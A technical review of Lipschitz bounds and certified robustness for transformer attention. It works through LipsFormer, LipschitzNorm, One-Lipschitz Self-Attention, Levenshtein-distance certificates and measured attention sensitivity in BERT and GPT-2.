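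This task is small compared with current language-model training, which uses trillions of tokens, so the near-equal losses are weak evidence of how contractive attention would affect performance at scale. The experiment also did not produce a certified model, because only the attention blocks were contractive. The feed-forward blocks and layer normalization had no such constraint, and Kim and colleagues did not measure robustness.

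### Rescaling the scores

Dasoulas and colleagues wanted a bound for a practical reason: attention networks on graphs became hard to train when they were deep. Their method, LipschitzNorm, keeps the inner product and replaces the divisor √d with one that depends on the input:

score_ij = q_i·k_j / max(u·v, u·w, v·w)

Here u is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths of all the queries, v is the length of the longest key, and w is the length of the longest value. The divisor is at least u·v, which no inner product can exceed in magnitude, so every score lies between −1 and 1. If the tokens move further apart, the values grow but the scores become less sensitive. In the three-token example, the divisor is √2·t² and the Jacobian entry is about 0.80 for every t.

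When there are as many queries as keys, the resulting Euclidean bound for joint changes in the queries, keys and values is e^√3 + 2√6, or about 10.6. In self-attention, all three come from the same tokens, which adds a factor of at most √3 if W_Q, W_K and W_V each have spectral norm 1, giving a bound of about 18 for a head. Unlike the bound on L2 attention, this one does not grow with sequence length, but it would still reach about 10¹⁵ over twelve layers.

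On long sequences, the rescaling makes attention almost uniform. With scores between −1 and 1, no weight can be more than e² (about 7.4) times another, so among 1,024 tokens, none can receive more than 0.7% of the attention. In practice the limit is tighter, because u sums over all the queries. If 1,024 queries have equal length, every score lies within 1/32 of zero, and the largest possible weight is only about 6% above an equal share. The later scaled cosine attention avoids this dependence on the number of queries by dividing each score by the lengths of its own query and key.

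This is less of a problem for graphs. A graph attention network updates each node, such as a paper in a citation network, by attending only to the nodes linked to it. In Cora, a standard data set of 2,708 papers with 5,429 links, each paper has about four neighbours on average, and one neighbour out of four can still get 71% of the weight. The query in such a network is a learned parameter instead of an input, which allows a simpler divisor and a bound of at most about 5.5 when there are no more outputs than inputs.

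Dasoulas and colleagues trained a 20-layer graph attention network to predict the subject of each paper in Cora. The gradients of its attention weights reached the order of 10⁸ within 100 passes through the data, but remained stable with LipschitzNorm. The next table gives the percentage test accuracy of deeper networks on the same task.

| Network | 15 layers | 30 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 38.2 | 29.5 |
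| With residual connections | 76.1 | 63.5 |
| With LipschitzNorm | 79.4 | 69.3 |
| With both | 80.2 | 69.4 |

Residual connections alone account for most of the recovery at 15 layers, and LipschitzNorm adds a few points. Neither makes depth worthwhile here, since a plain two-layer network reaches 82.3%. Depth helps when information has to travel further. After Dasoulas and colleagues deleted the descriptions of all unlabelled papers, the best plain network on Cora had 4 layers and 65.3% accuracy, and the best one with LipschitzNorm had 11 layers and 75.3%. On PubMed, a larger citation network, LipschitzNorm raised the best accuracy from 63.1% with 4 layers to 73.3% with 15. They did not test robustness to altered inputs, and they experimented only on graphs, where the lists of neighbours are too short to reveal the method's main weakness.

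## Whole transformers assembled from bounded parts, 2022–2023

Bounding attention alone does not bound a transformer, because layer normalization and residual connections can also amplify changes. Researchers tried to control all the parts together in two papers written for ICLR 2023, a machine-learning conference. In *LipsFormer*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) rebuilt vision transformers to train stably. *Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* (2023) introduced a text classifier designed to give robustness certificates.

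Transformers usually need a warmup, a period at the start of training in which the learning rate rises slowly from near zero. Without it, training often diverges. Qi and colleagues trace this divergence to parts of the network with no Lipschitz bound. The gradient passes backwards through the Jacobian of every layer, so a single layer with a very large Jacobian can produce a huge change to the weights. They replace layer normalization, dot-product attention, the plain residual connection and the usual random initialization.

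### Normalization without division

The Jacobian of layer normalization removes changes that shift all entries equally or stretch the centred vector. It multiplies changes in every other direction by one over the standard deviation of the token's entries, so if that standard deviation is 0.001, the layer magnifies most small changes a thousandfold.

Qi and colleagues conclude that layer normalization has no Lipschitz bound. This is true of the formula they analyse, which leaves out the small constant that caps the gain in practical implementations.

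Their replacement, CenterNorm, subtracts the mean and omits the division:

CenterNorm(x) = γ · D/(D − 1) · (x − mean of x) + β

Here D is the number of entries, and γ and β are the learned scale and shift, which start at 1 and 0. The factor D/(D − 1) is a heuristic to make up for the direction that centring removes. It is also the layer's Lipschitz constant at the start of training, about 1.016 for 64 entries, which Qi and colleagues round to 1. In their smallest CSwin-based model, which has 25 blocks with two CenterNorms each, these factors multiply to only about 1.26.

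CenterNorm is linear, so doubling a token vector doubles its output. Unlike layer normalization, it therefore does not limit the length of the vectors that reach attention. Dot-product attention would again be exposed to widely spread tokens, so the attention layer itself has to limit their effect.

### Scaled cosine attention

LipsFormer does this by rescaling each query, key and value to a length just below 1:

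q_i = x_i W_Q / √(‖x_i W_Q‖² + ε)

with the same formula for keys and values. The score of tokens i and j is τ·q_i·k_j, which is practically τ times the cosine of the angle between the query and the key. The output is the weighted average of the rescaled values, multiplied by a number ν. Both τ and ν can be fixed or learned.

With τ = 12, the value Qi and colleagues used, scores run from −12 to 12. If one key among 1,024 points in the same direction as the query and the others are at right angles to it, that key's token gets 99.4% of the attention. So a head can focus on one distant token, which neither tied L2 attention nor LipschitzNorm allows on long sequences. W_Q and W_K can also differ.

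An earlier vision transformer, Swin V2, also used cosine scores but left its values at their original length. Qi and colleagues point out that this version has no Lipschitz bound, because bounded scores can still shift weight between two tokens whose values lie arbitrarily far apart. Rescaling the values removes this problem, but the length of a token's value can then no longer indicate the token's importance.

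The smoothing term ε is needed because a zero vector has no direction. Near zero, a tiny movement can reverse a vector's direction, and the rescaling there has a slope of 1/√ε, or 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶. For the tokens 0, t and −t, with all weights equal to 1 and τ = 12, the Jacobian entry for the first token is about 8,333 for any t well above 0.001. With dot-product attention, it was 67 at t = 10 and 6,667 at t = 100. Cosine attention stops this growth, but at this input it is steeper than dot-product attention was in either case. It does limit the total effect, since no output can be longer than ν. Without ε, the layer jumps at zero and has no Lipschitz bound, so any implementation that sets ε to zero loses the guarantee.

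### The size of the attention bound

Theorem 1 of *LipsFormer* gives this Euclidean bound for one head:

(2ν/√ε) · [ N(N − 1)·τ·‖W_K‖ + (N − 1)·τ·‖W_Q‖ + N·‖W_V‖ ]

N is the number of tokens that attend to one another. In a model such as Swin, which restricts attention to small windows of the image, N is the number of patches in a window. For 128 tokens, τ = 12, ν = 1, ε = 10⁻⁶ and weight matrices of spectral norm 1, the bound for a single layer is about 3.9 × 10⁸, and the term with N(N − 1) accounts for 99% of it.

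Nair roughly halves this, to about 2.0 × 10⁸, by replacing the original proof's softmax constant of (N − 1)/N with the correct value of ½.

A more direct argument reduces the bound much further. Suppose every token moves by at most r. Each query, key and value then moves by at most 1,000·r. Because they all have length below 1, each score moves by at most 2·12·1,000·r, which moves the weighted average of the values by at most 24,000·r. The movement of the values themselves adds at most 1,000·r. The layer therefore has a bound of 25,000 for any sequence length, when a change is measured by the largest movement of any token. Converting to the Euclidean norm multiplies the bound by √128, giving about 283,000, which is about 1,400 times smaller than the published figure.

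The direct argument also fixes a gap in the published proof, which bounds the effect on only one output token and omits the factor of up to √N needed to cover all of them. The published bound still holds because other steps in the proof are loose enough to make up for the missing factor.

The Lipschitz constant is at least 1,000 at these settings, because if all the tokens are zero and all move slightly in the same direction, every output moves 1,000 times as far. Raising ε to 1 would lower both figures by a factor of 1,000, but vectors much shorter than 1 would then stay short and have little influence on the scores. For queries, keys and values of length 8, the slope of the rescaling is at most about ⅛, and the same argument gives a local bound of about 3 instead of 25,000. The global bound is therefore large mainly because of inputs near zero, which a trained model may seldom produce.

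For multi-head attention, Qi and colleagues divide the concatenated output by the number of heads, H. This more than offsets the effect of concatenation, which multiplies the bound by only √H when the heads have equal bounds.

### Why the residual weights depend on depth

LipsFormer gives each residual block a small weight α, so that the output is x + α·f(x). The weight is a learned vector, with one entry per channel. Suppose there are M blocks, every α starts at 1/M, and no f has a bound above κ. Each block then has bound 1 + κ/M, and the whole stack has at most

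(1 + κ/M)^M ≤ e^κ

The inequality holds because 1 + z never exceeds e^z. Setting z = κ/M and multiplying M such factors gives an exponent of κ, regardless of the number of blocks. With κ = 1, the bound is 2.61 for 12 blocks and 2.70 for 100, and it never exceeds 2.72. Plain residual connections would give 4,096 for 12 blocks and about 10³⁰ for 100.

The averaged residual connections described earlier give a smaller Lipschitz bound because they also shrink x. For 12 blocks with κ = 2, the bound is 2.6, compared with 6.4 for weighted residuals.

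The argument controls the effect of depth but does not reduce κ, the bound of the worst block, so the proven global bound for a stack of such layers is vacuous. Twelve attention blocks with the bound of 3.9 × 10⁸ and α = 1/12 give about 10⁹⁰. The simplified bound e^κ is far larger, with some 170 million digits. Even the sharper figure of 283,000 gives about 3 × 10⁵².

For the feed-forward blocks and convolutions, Qi and colleagues apply spectral normalization once to the random starting weights, which they call spectral initialization. The matrices, residual weights and learned scales are unconstrained during training, although Qi and colleagues note that one could restrict them to a fixed range. Their plots show the average size of α growing early in training before it levels off. A trained LipsFormer with ε above zero still has a finite Lipschitz bound, since its weights are finite, but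 the training method does not keep that bound small. Qi and colleagues report no Lipschitz bound or certified radius for a trained model.

They also list DropPath, which skips residual blocks at random during training, among the ways to lower the bound. A skipped block has a Lipschitz bound of 1, but all blocks are active when the finished model classifies an image, so DropPath can't improve a certificate.

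### Accuracy on ImageNet

Qi and colleagues based versions of LipsFormer on two existing vision transformers, Swin, which computes attention within square windows, and CSwin, which uses cross-shaped windows. They trained these versions on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly after 300 passes through the data. The original models used warmup and the LipsFormer versions did not.

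| Size | Swin | LipsFormer-Swin | CSwin | LipsFormer-CSwin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 81.3 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 83.5 |
| Small | 83.0 | 83.5 | 83.6 | 83.8 |
| Base | 83.5 | 84.0 | 84.2 | 84.6 |

LipsFormer scores higher in every pair, but it is also slightly larger, with about 11% more computation than Swin at the smallest size, and its blocks contain extra convolutions. In shorter runs of 100 passes, removing those convolutions from the smallest CSwin-based model lowered its accuracy from 81.6% to 80.7%. That loss is about as big as the model's advantage over CSwin, so the comparison doesn't show that Lipschitz continuity improves accuracy. The results do establish that a transformer made of bounded parts can match ordinary ones on a large image task, which the earlier experiments on characters and citation graphs could not.

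The same short runs give more direct evidence on stability. Adding five passes of warmup gave 81.2%, so the model did not need it. Training diverged when dot-product attention replaced cosine attention, and failed to converge with layer normalization. L2 attention reached 81.3%, close to the 81.6% of cosine attention. Training worked with residual weights that started at 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, but diverged at 0.4. A standard random initialization did as well as the spectral one, which starts with matrices of norm exactly 1.

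These tests changed one part of LipsFormer at a time, but the parts depend on one another. Training diverged with dot-product attention in a network whose normalization doesn't limit the length of tokens. Ordinary transformers combine dot-product attention with layer normalization, which does, and they train well with warmup.

Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026), in *ART*, compared LipsFormer's resistance to adversarial examples with that of other designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They used a small vision transformer and let attacks shift each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The attacks included FGSM, which takes a single step along the gradient, and PGD-2, a short iterative attack.

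| Attention | Clean accuracy | Under FGSM | Under PGD-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot-product | 87.1 | 45.6 | 22.4 |
| L2 | 79.7 | 40.0 | 13.4 |
| LipschitzNorm | 75.8 | 33.7 | 7.8 |
| LipsFormer | 71.1 | 31.5 | 4.2 |

All three bounded designs did worse than the ordinary transformer, both with and without an attack. LipsFormer had done well on ImageNet, so its low clean accuracy here suggests that the training recipe did not suit it, and the ranking may partly reflect tuning. Still, the result is unsurprising, because a global bound in the hundreds of millions places no practical limit on an attacker, and training did nothing to make the bound small relative to the margins.

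### One-Lipschitz Self-Attention

*Certifiably Robust Transformers with 1-Lipschitz Self-Attention* introduces One-Lipschitz Self-Attention (OLSA), which makes all the linear maps in attention orthogonal in order to produce useful certificates. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so all its singular values are 1. Dividing a matrix by its spectral norm gives the same Lipschitz bound but sets only the largest singular value to 1. The others can be close to zero, in which case most signals fade as they pass through many layers and the margins shrink with them.

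Orthogonal weights can't make dot-product attention globally Lipschitz, since the 2020 proof covers all nonzero weights. Any finite bound also requires limiting the tokens or changing the scores. For the softmax part, OLSA bounds the response of each attention weight separately and combines the bounds in a weighted sum.

The experiments covered sentiment classification on Yelp reviews and on SST, a set of sentences from film reviews, and duplicate-question detection on QQP, which comes from Quora. The table gives Euclidean certified radii in embedding space, next to those of the best earlier certification method.

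| Model | Data | Earlier method | OLSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers | Yelp | 0.061 | 1.733 |
| 3 layers | SST | 0.110 | 0.979 |
| Classifier on top of BERT | QQP | 0.071 | 0.368 |

The gains are large, about 28-fold on Yelp and ninefold on SST. However, only certified robust accuracy would show whether OLSA's stability came with more errors.

The softmax bound is also in doubt. Nair notes that the OLSA work gave the softmax a Lipschitz constant of ¼, when the correct value is ½. A quarter is the fastest rate at which one attention weight can change with its own score. But if two tokens share the attention equally and one score rises by h while the other falls by h, each weight changes by about h/2, twice as fast. If the certificates rely on ¼, each layer's bound could be too small by a factor of up to two, and a three-layer model's bound by up to eight. Dividing the radii by eight would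 leave 0.217 on Yelp and 0.122 on SST. Both would still be larger than the earlier method's radii, though only slightly on SST.

### What an embedding radius means for words

A certificate in embedding space covers every change to the token vectors whose total Euclidean length is within a given radius. Replacing a word moves one vector from the old word's embedding to the new one's. If each replacement moves a vector by 0.5, a radius of 0.979 covers three replacements, a total change of √3 × 0.5, or 0.87, but not four, a total change of 1.

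The radius is therefore informative only when compared with the distances between word embeddings. Doubling every embedding and halving the first matrix that multiplies it leaves the classifier's answers unchanged but doubles all its certified radii. The OLSA comparison avoids this problem by using the same embedding space for both methods, but a radius of 1.733 on Yelp doesn't by itself show how many words an attacker may change.

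Distance between word vectors is a poor measure of insertions and deletions. If someone adds a word at the front of a 20-word sentence, every later position receives the vector of its neighbour. If neighbouring words are a distance of 1 apart, those 20 positions alone produce a Euclidean change of about 4.5, although the reader sees only one extra word. Nearly all the points within the certified radius also correspond to no text, so the classifier has to be stable against many changes that nobody could type.

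The certified radius is even harder to relate to word changes for the classifier on top of BERT, a widely used language model from 2018. In that classifier, OLSA acts on BERT's output vectors. Changing one word can alter all of those vectors, and BERT's own layers have no useful bound on how much. The radius of 0.368 therefore applies only to changes in BERT's output and gives no guarantee about changes to the input text.

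### Certifying edits directly

*Certified Robustness under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) measures changes to the text by Levenshtein distance instead of by a radius in embedding space. This distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another.

Bound propagation, the main earlier approach, handles such edits poorly. It encloses all allowed inputs in a box, with a lower and an upper limit for each number. If an attacker may replace any one character, the box has to allow replacements at every position at once, so it contains every possible text of that length. Some methods avoid this by allowing only a short list of synonyms for each word. Another method checks the possible replacements one by one, which can take tens of thousands of runs for a long text. The box has a fixed length,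 so it can't represent insertions or deletions.

LipsLev gives a Lipschitz bound with respect to the number of character edits. Between layers, where the characters have become vectors, it measures change by the ERP distance. This is the smallest total over all ways of matching two sequences in order, where each matched pair adds the distance between its vectors and each unmatched vector adds its length. The sequences (3, 5) and (3, 1, 5) are at distance 1, because dropping the 1 makes them equal. A position-by-position comparison would also count the 5 as changed.

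One edit moves the sequence of embeddings by at most M(E), which is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. In a convolution of width q, a changed vector reaches q neighbouring outputs through q matrices, so the total change grows by at most the sum of their norms, M(K). The classifier then adds up the vectors at all positions and computes its scores from the sum. For classes a and b with l convolutions, the gap between the two scores changes per edit by at most

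G = ‖w_a − w_b‖ · M(K₁) · … · M(K_l) · M(E)

where w_a and w_b are the final weights for the two classes. The number of certified edits is the gap divided by G, rounded down, for whichever rival class gives the smallest result. With a gap of 5 and G = 2, for example, no two edits can make class b overtake class a. Since M(E) is part of the bound, rescaling the embeddings no longer changes the certificate.

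LipsLev keeps the bound at 1 during training. On AG-News, a collection of news items in four topics, it certified 38.80% of test items as correct under any one edit and 13.93% under any two. Verification needs only one run of the network and was four to seven orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods across four data sets. The four topics are equally common, so a classifier that always gives the same answer would score 25% at any number of edits, more than LipsLev does at two. The result shows that deterministic certificates for insertions and deletions are possible, but it is far from a practical defence.

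The approach also applies only to convolutional classifiers, although Abad Rocamora and colleagues expect it to extend to more complex models. Attention makes this harder because one character can affect every output, rather than just a few neighbours as in a convolution, and the ERP distance sums these effects. A layer that copies one token into all N positions has a Lipschitz constant of N in this distance, compared with √N in the Euclidean norm.

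Verification without Lipschitz bounds has gone further here. In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2024) verify decoder-only transformers, the type that generates text, against edits that may change the length of the input. The equivalence in the title lets them treat such a transformer as a recurrent network that reads one token at a time.

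### Penalizing the sensitivity of attention

Bouri and colleagues keep ordinary attention and train it to be less sensitive. They argue that a single global constant is too coarse, because a transformer may react strongly to some inputs and hardly at all to others. Their attention sensitivity tensor contains an upper limit on the partial derivative of each output number with respect to each input number, over a stated set of inputs. They derive these limits with interval arithmetic, starting from limits on the tokens and working through the queries, keys, scores and attention weights. The training loss includes the sum of all the tensor's entries over all attention layers.

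For a 256-token text in BERT-base, the full tensor would have over three billion entries for each of 144 heads. Yet training took 4.52 minutes per pass through the IMDB film reviews, compared with 4.48 for ordinary fine-tuning. The penalty in those runs must therefore be an approximation of the tensor that takes less computation.

The models of Bouri and colleagues held up well against the attacks they were tested on. On 1,000 IMDB reviews, TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms, reduced ordinary BERT's accuracy from 92.1% to 10.3%, while their model's accuracy fell from 91.9% to 85.3%. On CIFAR-10, their version of the small vision transformer scored 48.3% under the PGD-2 attack, about 26 points more than the ordinary one.

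They also report certified accuracies of 99.4% on IMDB at an embedding radius of 0.1 and 93.8% at a radius of 1. Both exceed the model's clean accuracy because they count all stable predictions, even incorrect ones. They also don't prove robustness, because the formula divides the margin by the sensitivity of the leading score and ignores that the runner-up can rise as the leader falls. The proof requires the gradient of the leading score at an unknown point between the original and the altered input, but the final formula uses the gradient at the original input, and the reported radii only approximate that gradient.

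A further proposition, that the largest entry of the tensor is a Lipschitz bound in the infinity norm, is incorrect. All the inputs can change at once in that norm, so the bound has to add up the entries for each output. For a function that sums 1,000 inputs, every entry is 1 but the Lipschitz constant is 1,000.

Bouri and colleagues illustrate their certificates with a map of words around "fantastic", and describe the synonyms inside each circle as replacements that can't change the prediction. The map shows only two of the space's 768 dimensions. Flattening the space this way can only shorten distances, so a word inside a circle may lie well outside the corresponding radius in the full space.

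## Sensitivity of ordinary attention on bounded inputs, 2023–2025

Dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz bound, but the tokens it receives in a working transformer have bounded length. With a learned scale of 1 and no shift, layer normalization gives every token of D entries a length of about √D, or 27.7 for the 768 entries in BERT and GPT-2. Other scales and shifts change these lengths, but every token's length is still at most some radius R. Castin and colleagues gave the most detailed analysis of how large the Lipschitz constant can be under this bound, mainly in the Euclidean norm.

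### A bound that grows like √N

For one head and N tokens of length at most R, they prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most

√3 · ‖W_V‖ · √( ‖A‖²R⁴(N + 1) + N )

Here A is again W_K W_Qᵀ/√d, and ‖·‖ is the spectral norm. No attention score can exceed ‖A‖R² in absolute value. The printed theorem has 4N + 1, but its proof gives N + 1, which matches the version for masked attention. For fixed R and weights, the bound grows like √N.

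The proof follows what happens when the tokens move by a total Euclidean distance of 1. As values, they shift each output by at most 1, which adds up to at most √N over all N outputs. As keys, they change every token's attention weights and shift each output by at most ‖A‖R², or √N·‖A‖R² in total. As a query, a token affects only its own output, so this contribution is at most ‖A‖R² for any sequence length. Castin and colleagues combine the three effects with an inequality that loses some precision. Adding them directly gives a smaller bound:

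‖W_V‖ · ( √N + (√N + 1)·‖A‖R² )

With N = 101, ‖W_V‖ = 1 and ‖A‖R² = 100, this is 1,115, compared with 1,749 from the theorem. The bound for several heads is the sum of the individual heads' bounds, each multiplied by the norm of that head's part of W_O.

Both formulas hold for every input within the radius, so they could support a certificate, but it would be vacuous. Multiplying a per-layer bound of 1,115 across twelve layers gives about 4 × 10³⁶, without counting the feed-forward blocks, residual connections or normalization.

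The factor √N comes from the Euclidean norm. Emadi's bound for the same kind of bounded input uses the max-token RMS norm and does not contain N, because an average of value vectors is never longer than the longest of them. Converting the bound to the Euclidean norm can restore the factor.

### Inputs that reach this growth

Castin and colleagues show that attention can really become this sensitive to sequence length. Their construction makes one token the focus of all the others. Suppose A has an eigenvector u with a negative eigenvalue −γ, so that multiplying u by A reverses it and scales it by γ. Place the first token at R·u and the other N − 1 at −R·u. Each of the others then has a score of γR² with the first token and −γR² with the rest, so the weight it gives to the first token is

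1 / ( 1 + (N − 1)·e^(−2γR²) )

For γR² = 5 and N = 101, that is 99.5%. If the values are unchanged, the layer nearly copies the first token into the 100 other positions, so its Euclidean constant is at least about √100 = 10. If A has only positive eigenvalues, the same idea works with the other tokens at R·u/2, but the scores need to be larger.

The construction works as long as the number of tokens N is at most about e^(2γR²). Castin and colleagues found values of γR² in the hundreds or thousands in BERT and GPT-2. Even when γR² is 100, the limit is about 10⁸⁷ tokens, which no practical input reaches.

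The copying example gives 10, far below the upper bound of 1,115, because it uses only the tokens' role as values. Their role as keys can add much more. Suppose the tokens are two-dimensional, A is the identity and R = 10, with 100 tokens at (5, 0) and one at about (5.92, 7). Each of the 100 then gives half its attention to the odd one. If the odd token moves 0.01 to the right, its scores rise by 0.05 and its weights by 0.0125. Since it lies about 7 away from the others, each of the 100 outputs moves by about 0.089. The Euclidean constant for these settings is therefore between 89 and 1,115, so the upper bound is loose by a factor of at most 13.

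### Very large tokens and very long sequences

If N stays fixed and R grows, the upper bound grows like R², as does the steepest slope in the 2020 proof. But Castin and colleagues show that this growth is exceptional. For almost any sequence, if all the tokens are multiplied by R, the local Lipschitz constant at the scaled sequence eventually falls to about ‖W_V‖·√N or less as R increases, a bound that does not depend on R.

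This happens because larger tokens have more widely separated scores, so each token gives nearly all its attention to a single other token. The weights' response to small changes in the scores then shrinks exponentially as R grows, while the other factors grow only like R², so the only sensitivity left comes from copying the attended token. The exceptions are inputs where two scores tie for the highest, such as the three-token example with its first token at exactly zero.

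A randomly chosen input has zero probability of being an exception, but a certificate must hold for exceptions too. In the three-token example at t = 100, moving the first token from 1 to 0 raises the slope from nearly zero to 6,667. Castin and colleagues also consider this regime too simple to describe trained models, whose tokens usually attend to several others.

For very long sequences, they treat the input as a cloud of points and measure changes with the 2-Wasserstein distance. Building on earlier calculations by other researchers, they obtain a bound that holds for any number of tokens:

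‖W_V‖ · (1 + 3‖A‖R²) · e^(2‖A‖R²)

With ‖W_V‖ = 1, this is about 30 when ‖A‖R² = 1 and about 2 × 10⁸⁹ when ‖A‖R² = 100. Exponential growth does occur, since a single token opposite a very large cluster gives a constant of about (γR²/2)·e^(γR²). But that example needs a cluster of about e^(2γR²) tokens, so the √N bound is the relevant one at any realistic sequence length.

The exponential bound is still useful in proofs that need only a finite constant. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* uses it to prove that a transformer can learn only a limited amount of new information from a prompt, however long the prompt is.

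This bound is much less useful for building a 1-Lipschitz layer. Dividing attention by a number like 10⁸⁹ would leave practically no output, as Castin and colleagues note. They suggest dividing by the √N bound when N is fixed, as in vision transformers, but in the example above that is still more than 1,000. Contractive L2 attention, which divided by a far smaller factor, already needed many more layers to match ordinary attention.

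Castin and colleagues were also the first to study the Lipschitz constant of masked attention. The √N bound and the result for large R also hold with the mask. For the infinite-length limit, they give each point an extra coordinate for its position in the sequence, compare only points at the same position, and obtain the same exponential bound. The copying construction still works with the mask because every later token can attend to the first.

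### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues then measured how sensitive attention layers are on real text. They took passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and AG-News, ten for each even length from 2 to 100 tokens, and recorded the vectors entering a given attention layer. The local Lipschitz constant at an input is the spectral norm of the layer's Jacobian there. At 100 tokens, the Jacobian has 76,800 rows and columns, so they estimated its norm without writing out the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the Jacobian and its transpose.

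The constant grew roughly like N^(1/4) in trained BERT, with and without a causal mask, and in a GPT-2 with random weights. At this rate, making a text 16 times as long doubles the constant, while the worst-case rate of √N would quadruple it.

In trained GPT-2, however, the Lipschitz constant sometimes grew faster than √N. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes a fixed R. GPT-2's learned position codes make the magnitude of its token vectors depend on the length of the text, even after layer normalization, so R changed with N. The slower rate is therefore not a general property of trained language models.

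Castin and colleagues also fed the layers artificial vectors based on their worst-case construction, and the constant grew like √N. For the two BERT models, these vectors were about as long as those from real text (15.5 and 21.5), so the worst case did not require unusually large tokens. The random GPT-2 needed vectors of length 100, compared with 27.7 for real text.

The gap between N^(1/4) and √N suggests that ordinary text seldom directs most tokens' attention to a single token. If a layer only copied tokens, and the most attended token received full attention from about √N others, the Lipschitz constant would grow like N^(1/4). At 100 tokens, that would be about 10 tokens rather than all 99 others. This is only one possible explanation, and Castin and colleagues did not identify the cause.

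The measured rate can't replace √N in a certificate because it comes from a sample of short passages, and each measurement describes the layer at a single point, not in the region around it. A certificate in embedding space also has to cover vectors that match no text, and the artificial inputs show that some of these make attention much more sensitive. No one has tested whether an attacker could write a text that produces such vectors.

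### The Lipschitz constant of the softmax

Every bound on attention has to account for how strongly the weights respond to the scores. Nair gives a short proof that the softmax has Lipschitz constant ½. If a token's attention weights are s_1, …, s_N, the Jacobian of the softmax has s_i(1 − s_i) on its diagonal and −s_i·s_j elsewhere. The absolute entries of row i add up to 2·s_i(1 − s_i), which is at most ½ because s(1 − s) is largest at s = ½, and the columns have the same sums. The largest row sum gives the constant in the infinity norm, the largest column sum gives it in the 1-norm, and a standard inequality extends this bound to every p-norm in between.

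Two equal scores show that the bound of ½ cannot be lowered. Moving them from 0 and 0 to 0.1 and −0.1 changes the weights from 0.5 each to about 0.5498 and 0.4502. The ratio of the change in weights to the change in scores is about 0.498, and smaller changes bring it closer to ½.

Nair also applied small random changes to the attention scores of trained models and recorded the largest ratio of the change in the softmax's output to the change in the scores. This ratio reached 0.4999 in GPT-2 and 0.4995 in Qwen3-8B, a more recent open-weight model, so trained models can come close to the softmax's worst case.

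Replacing a constant of 1 with ½ halves only the part of a bound that passes through the scores. A larger improvement has to use the attention weights, because the softmax is far less sensitive at most inputs than in the worst case.

### A bound that depends on the attention weights

Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, bound the sensitivity of the softmax using only a token's two largest attention weights, p₁ and p₂. In the Euclidean norm, the softmax Jacobian has spectral norm at most

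g = p₁ · (1 − p₁ + p₂)

g is 0 when one token gets all the attention and 1/N when N tokens share it equally, so it is ½ for two tokens. It never exceeds ½, which also proves the Euclidean case of Nair's theorem. Nair credits Yudin and colleagues with that upper bound. In a large vision transformer, g was on average within 3.5% of the true norm, while the estimate 2·p₁(1 − p₁) from Nair's proof was off by 85%.

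For a whole attention head, their bound on the Jacobian's spectral norm is

‖W_V‖ · ( ‖P‖ + 2·‖X‖²·‖A‖·m )

P is the matrix of attention weights, X is the matrix of tokens, and m, which g limits, is the largest softmax Jacobian norm over all tokens. Suppose all 101 tokens are identical, with ‖W_V‖ = 1 and ‖A‖R² = 100 as before. The weights are uniform, so m is 1/101, and the bound is 201 instead of 1,115. The true value is 1, because the token differences that could magnify a change are all zero.

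In the worst case, this bound grows in proportion to N, faster than √N. But on 5,000 ImageNet images, it was lower on average than the earlier bounds in the same large vision transformer. It was also lower in the vision part of Qwen3-VL-4B, with about 1,500 tokens per image. Yudin and colleagues did not calculate the true norm there because that would have taken too much computation.

They also derive a second √N bound, ‖W_V‖·√N·(1 + 2‖A‖R²), which holds for all inputs within radius R and improves on the theorem that Castin and colleagues printed. In the running example, this bound is 2,020, the printed theorem gives 3,486, and the corrected theorem gives 1,749.

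The bound based on attention weights is proved, but it holds only at the input where P was computed, so it can't support a certificate on its own. In the three-token example with t = 100 and the first token at 1, each token attends almost entirely to a single token, either itself or another, and the formula gives about 1.4. This value doesn't hold for all perturbations up to size 1, because the slope reaches 6,667 when the first token moves to 0. A valid certificate would have to bound the attention weights over the whole ball, as later methods do around single images.

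Concentrated attention doesn't necessarily make a layer insensitive, either. If all tokens attend to the same one, m is close to zero but ‖P‖ is √N, as in the copying example.

How sensitive uniform attention appears depends on the norm used to measure it. Suppose 1,000 tokens share the attention equally, and half of the scores rise by 0.01 while the other half fall by 0.01. Each weight changes by only 0.00001, so in the Euclidean norm the weights move one thousandth as far as the scores. But the absolute changes in the weights add up to 0.01, as much as the largest change in any score. Emadi measures sensitivity this second way and finds that it is largest when the tokens can be divided into two groups with equal total attention, as they can when attention is uniform over an even number of tokens.

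Emadi followed three GPT-2-style models with 774 million parameters through early training. The average largest attention weight rose from 0.010 to 0.174, so attention became much more concentrated. Yet in every sampled layer, at least half of the sampled tokens kept almost the maximum sensitivity by this measure.

### Training with the JaSMin penalty

Yudin and colleagues turned g into a training penalty called JaSMin (Jacobian Softmax norm Minimization). For each head in each layer, it adds the logarithm of the largest g among the tokens, multiplied by a chosen factor, to the training loss. This pushes each token's largest attention weight to be either small or close to 1. For example, keeping g at or below 0.09 forces that weight to be at most 0.1 or at least 0.9.

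A second form of the penalty is smallest when the top k attention weights are equal. It compares g with the same expression computed from the k-th and (k + 1)-th largest weights. It doesn't work directly with a causal mask, because the first few tokens have fewer than k others to attend to.

The penalty can also interfere with learning. The norm of the softmax Jacobian limits the gradients that train W_Q and W_K, so those gradients are small when attention is very even or very concentrated. Yudin and colleagues saw no vanishing gradients at the settings used for the main CIFAR-100 results, but a penalty a hundred times stronger led to poor classification.

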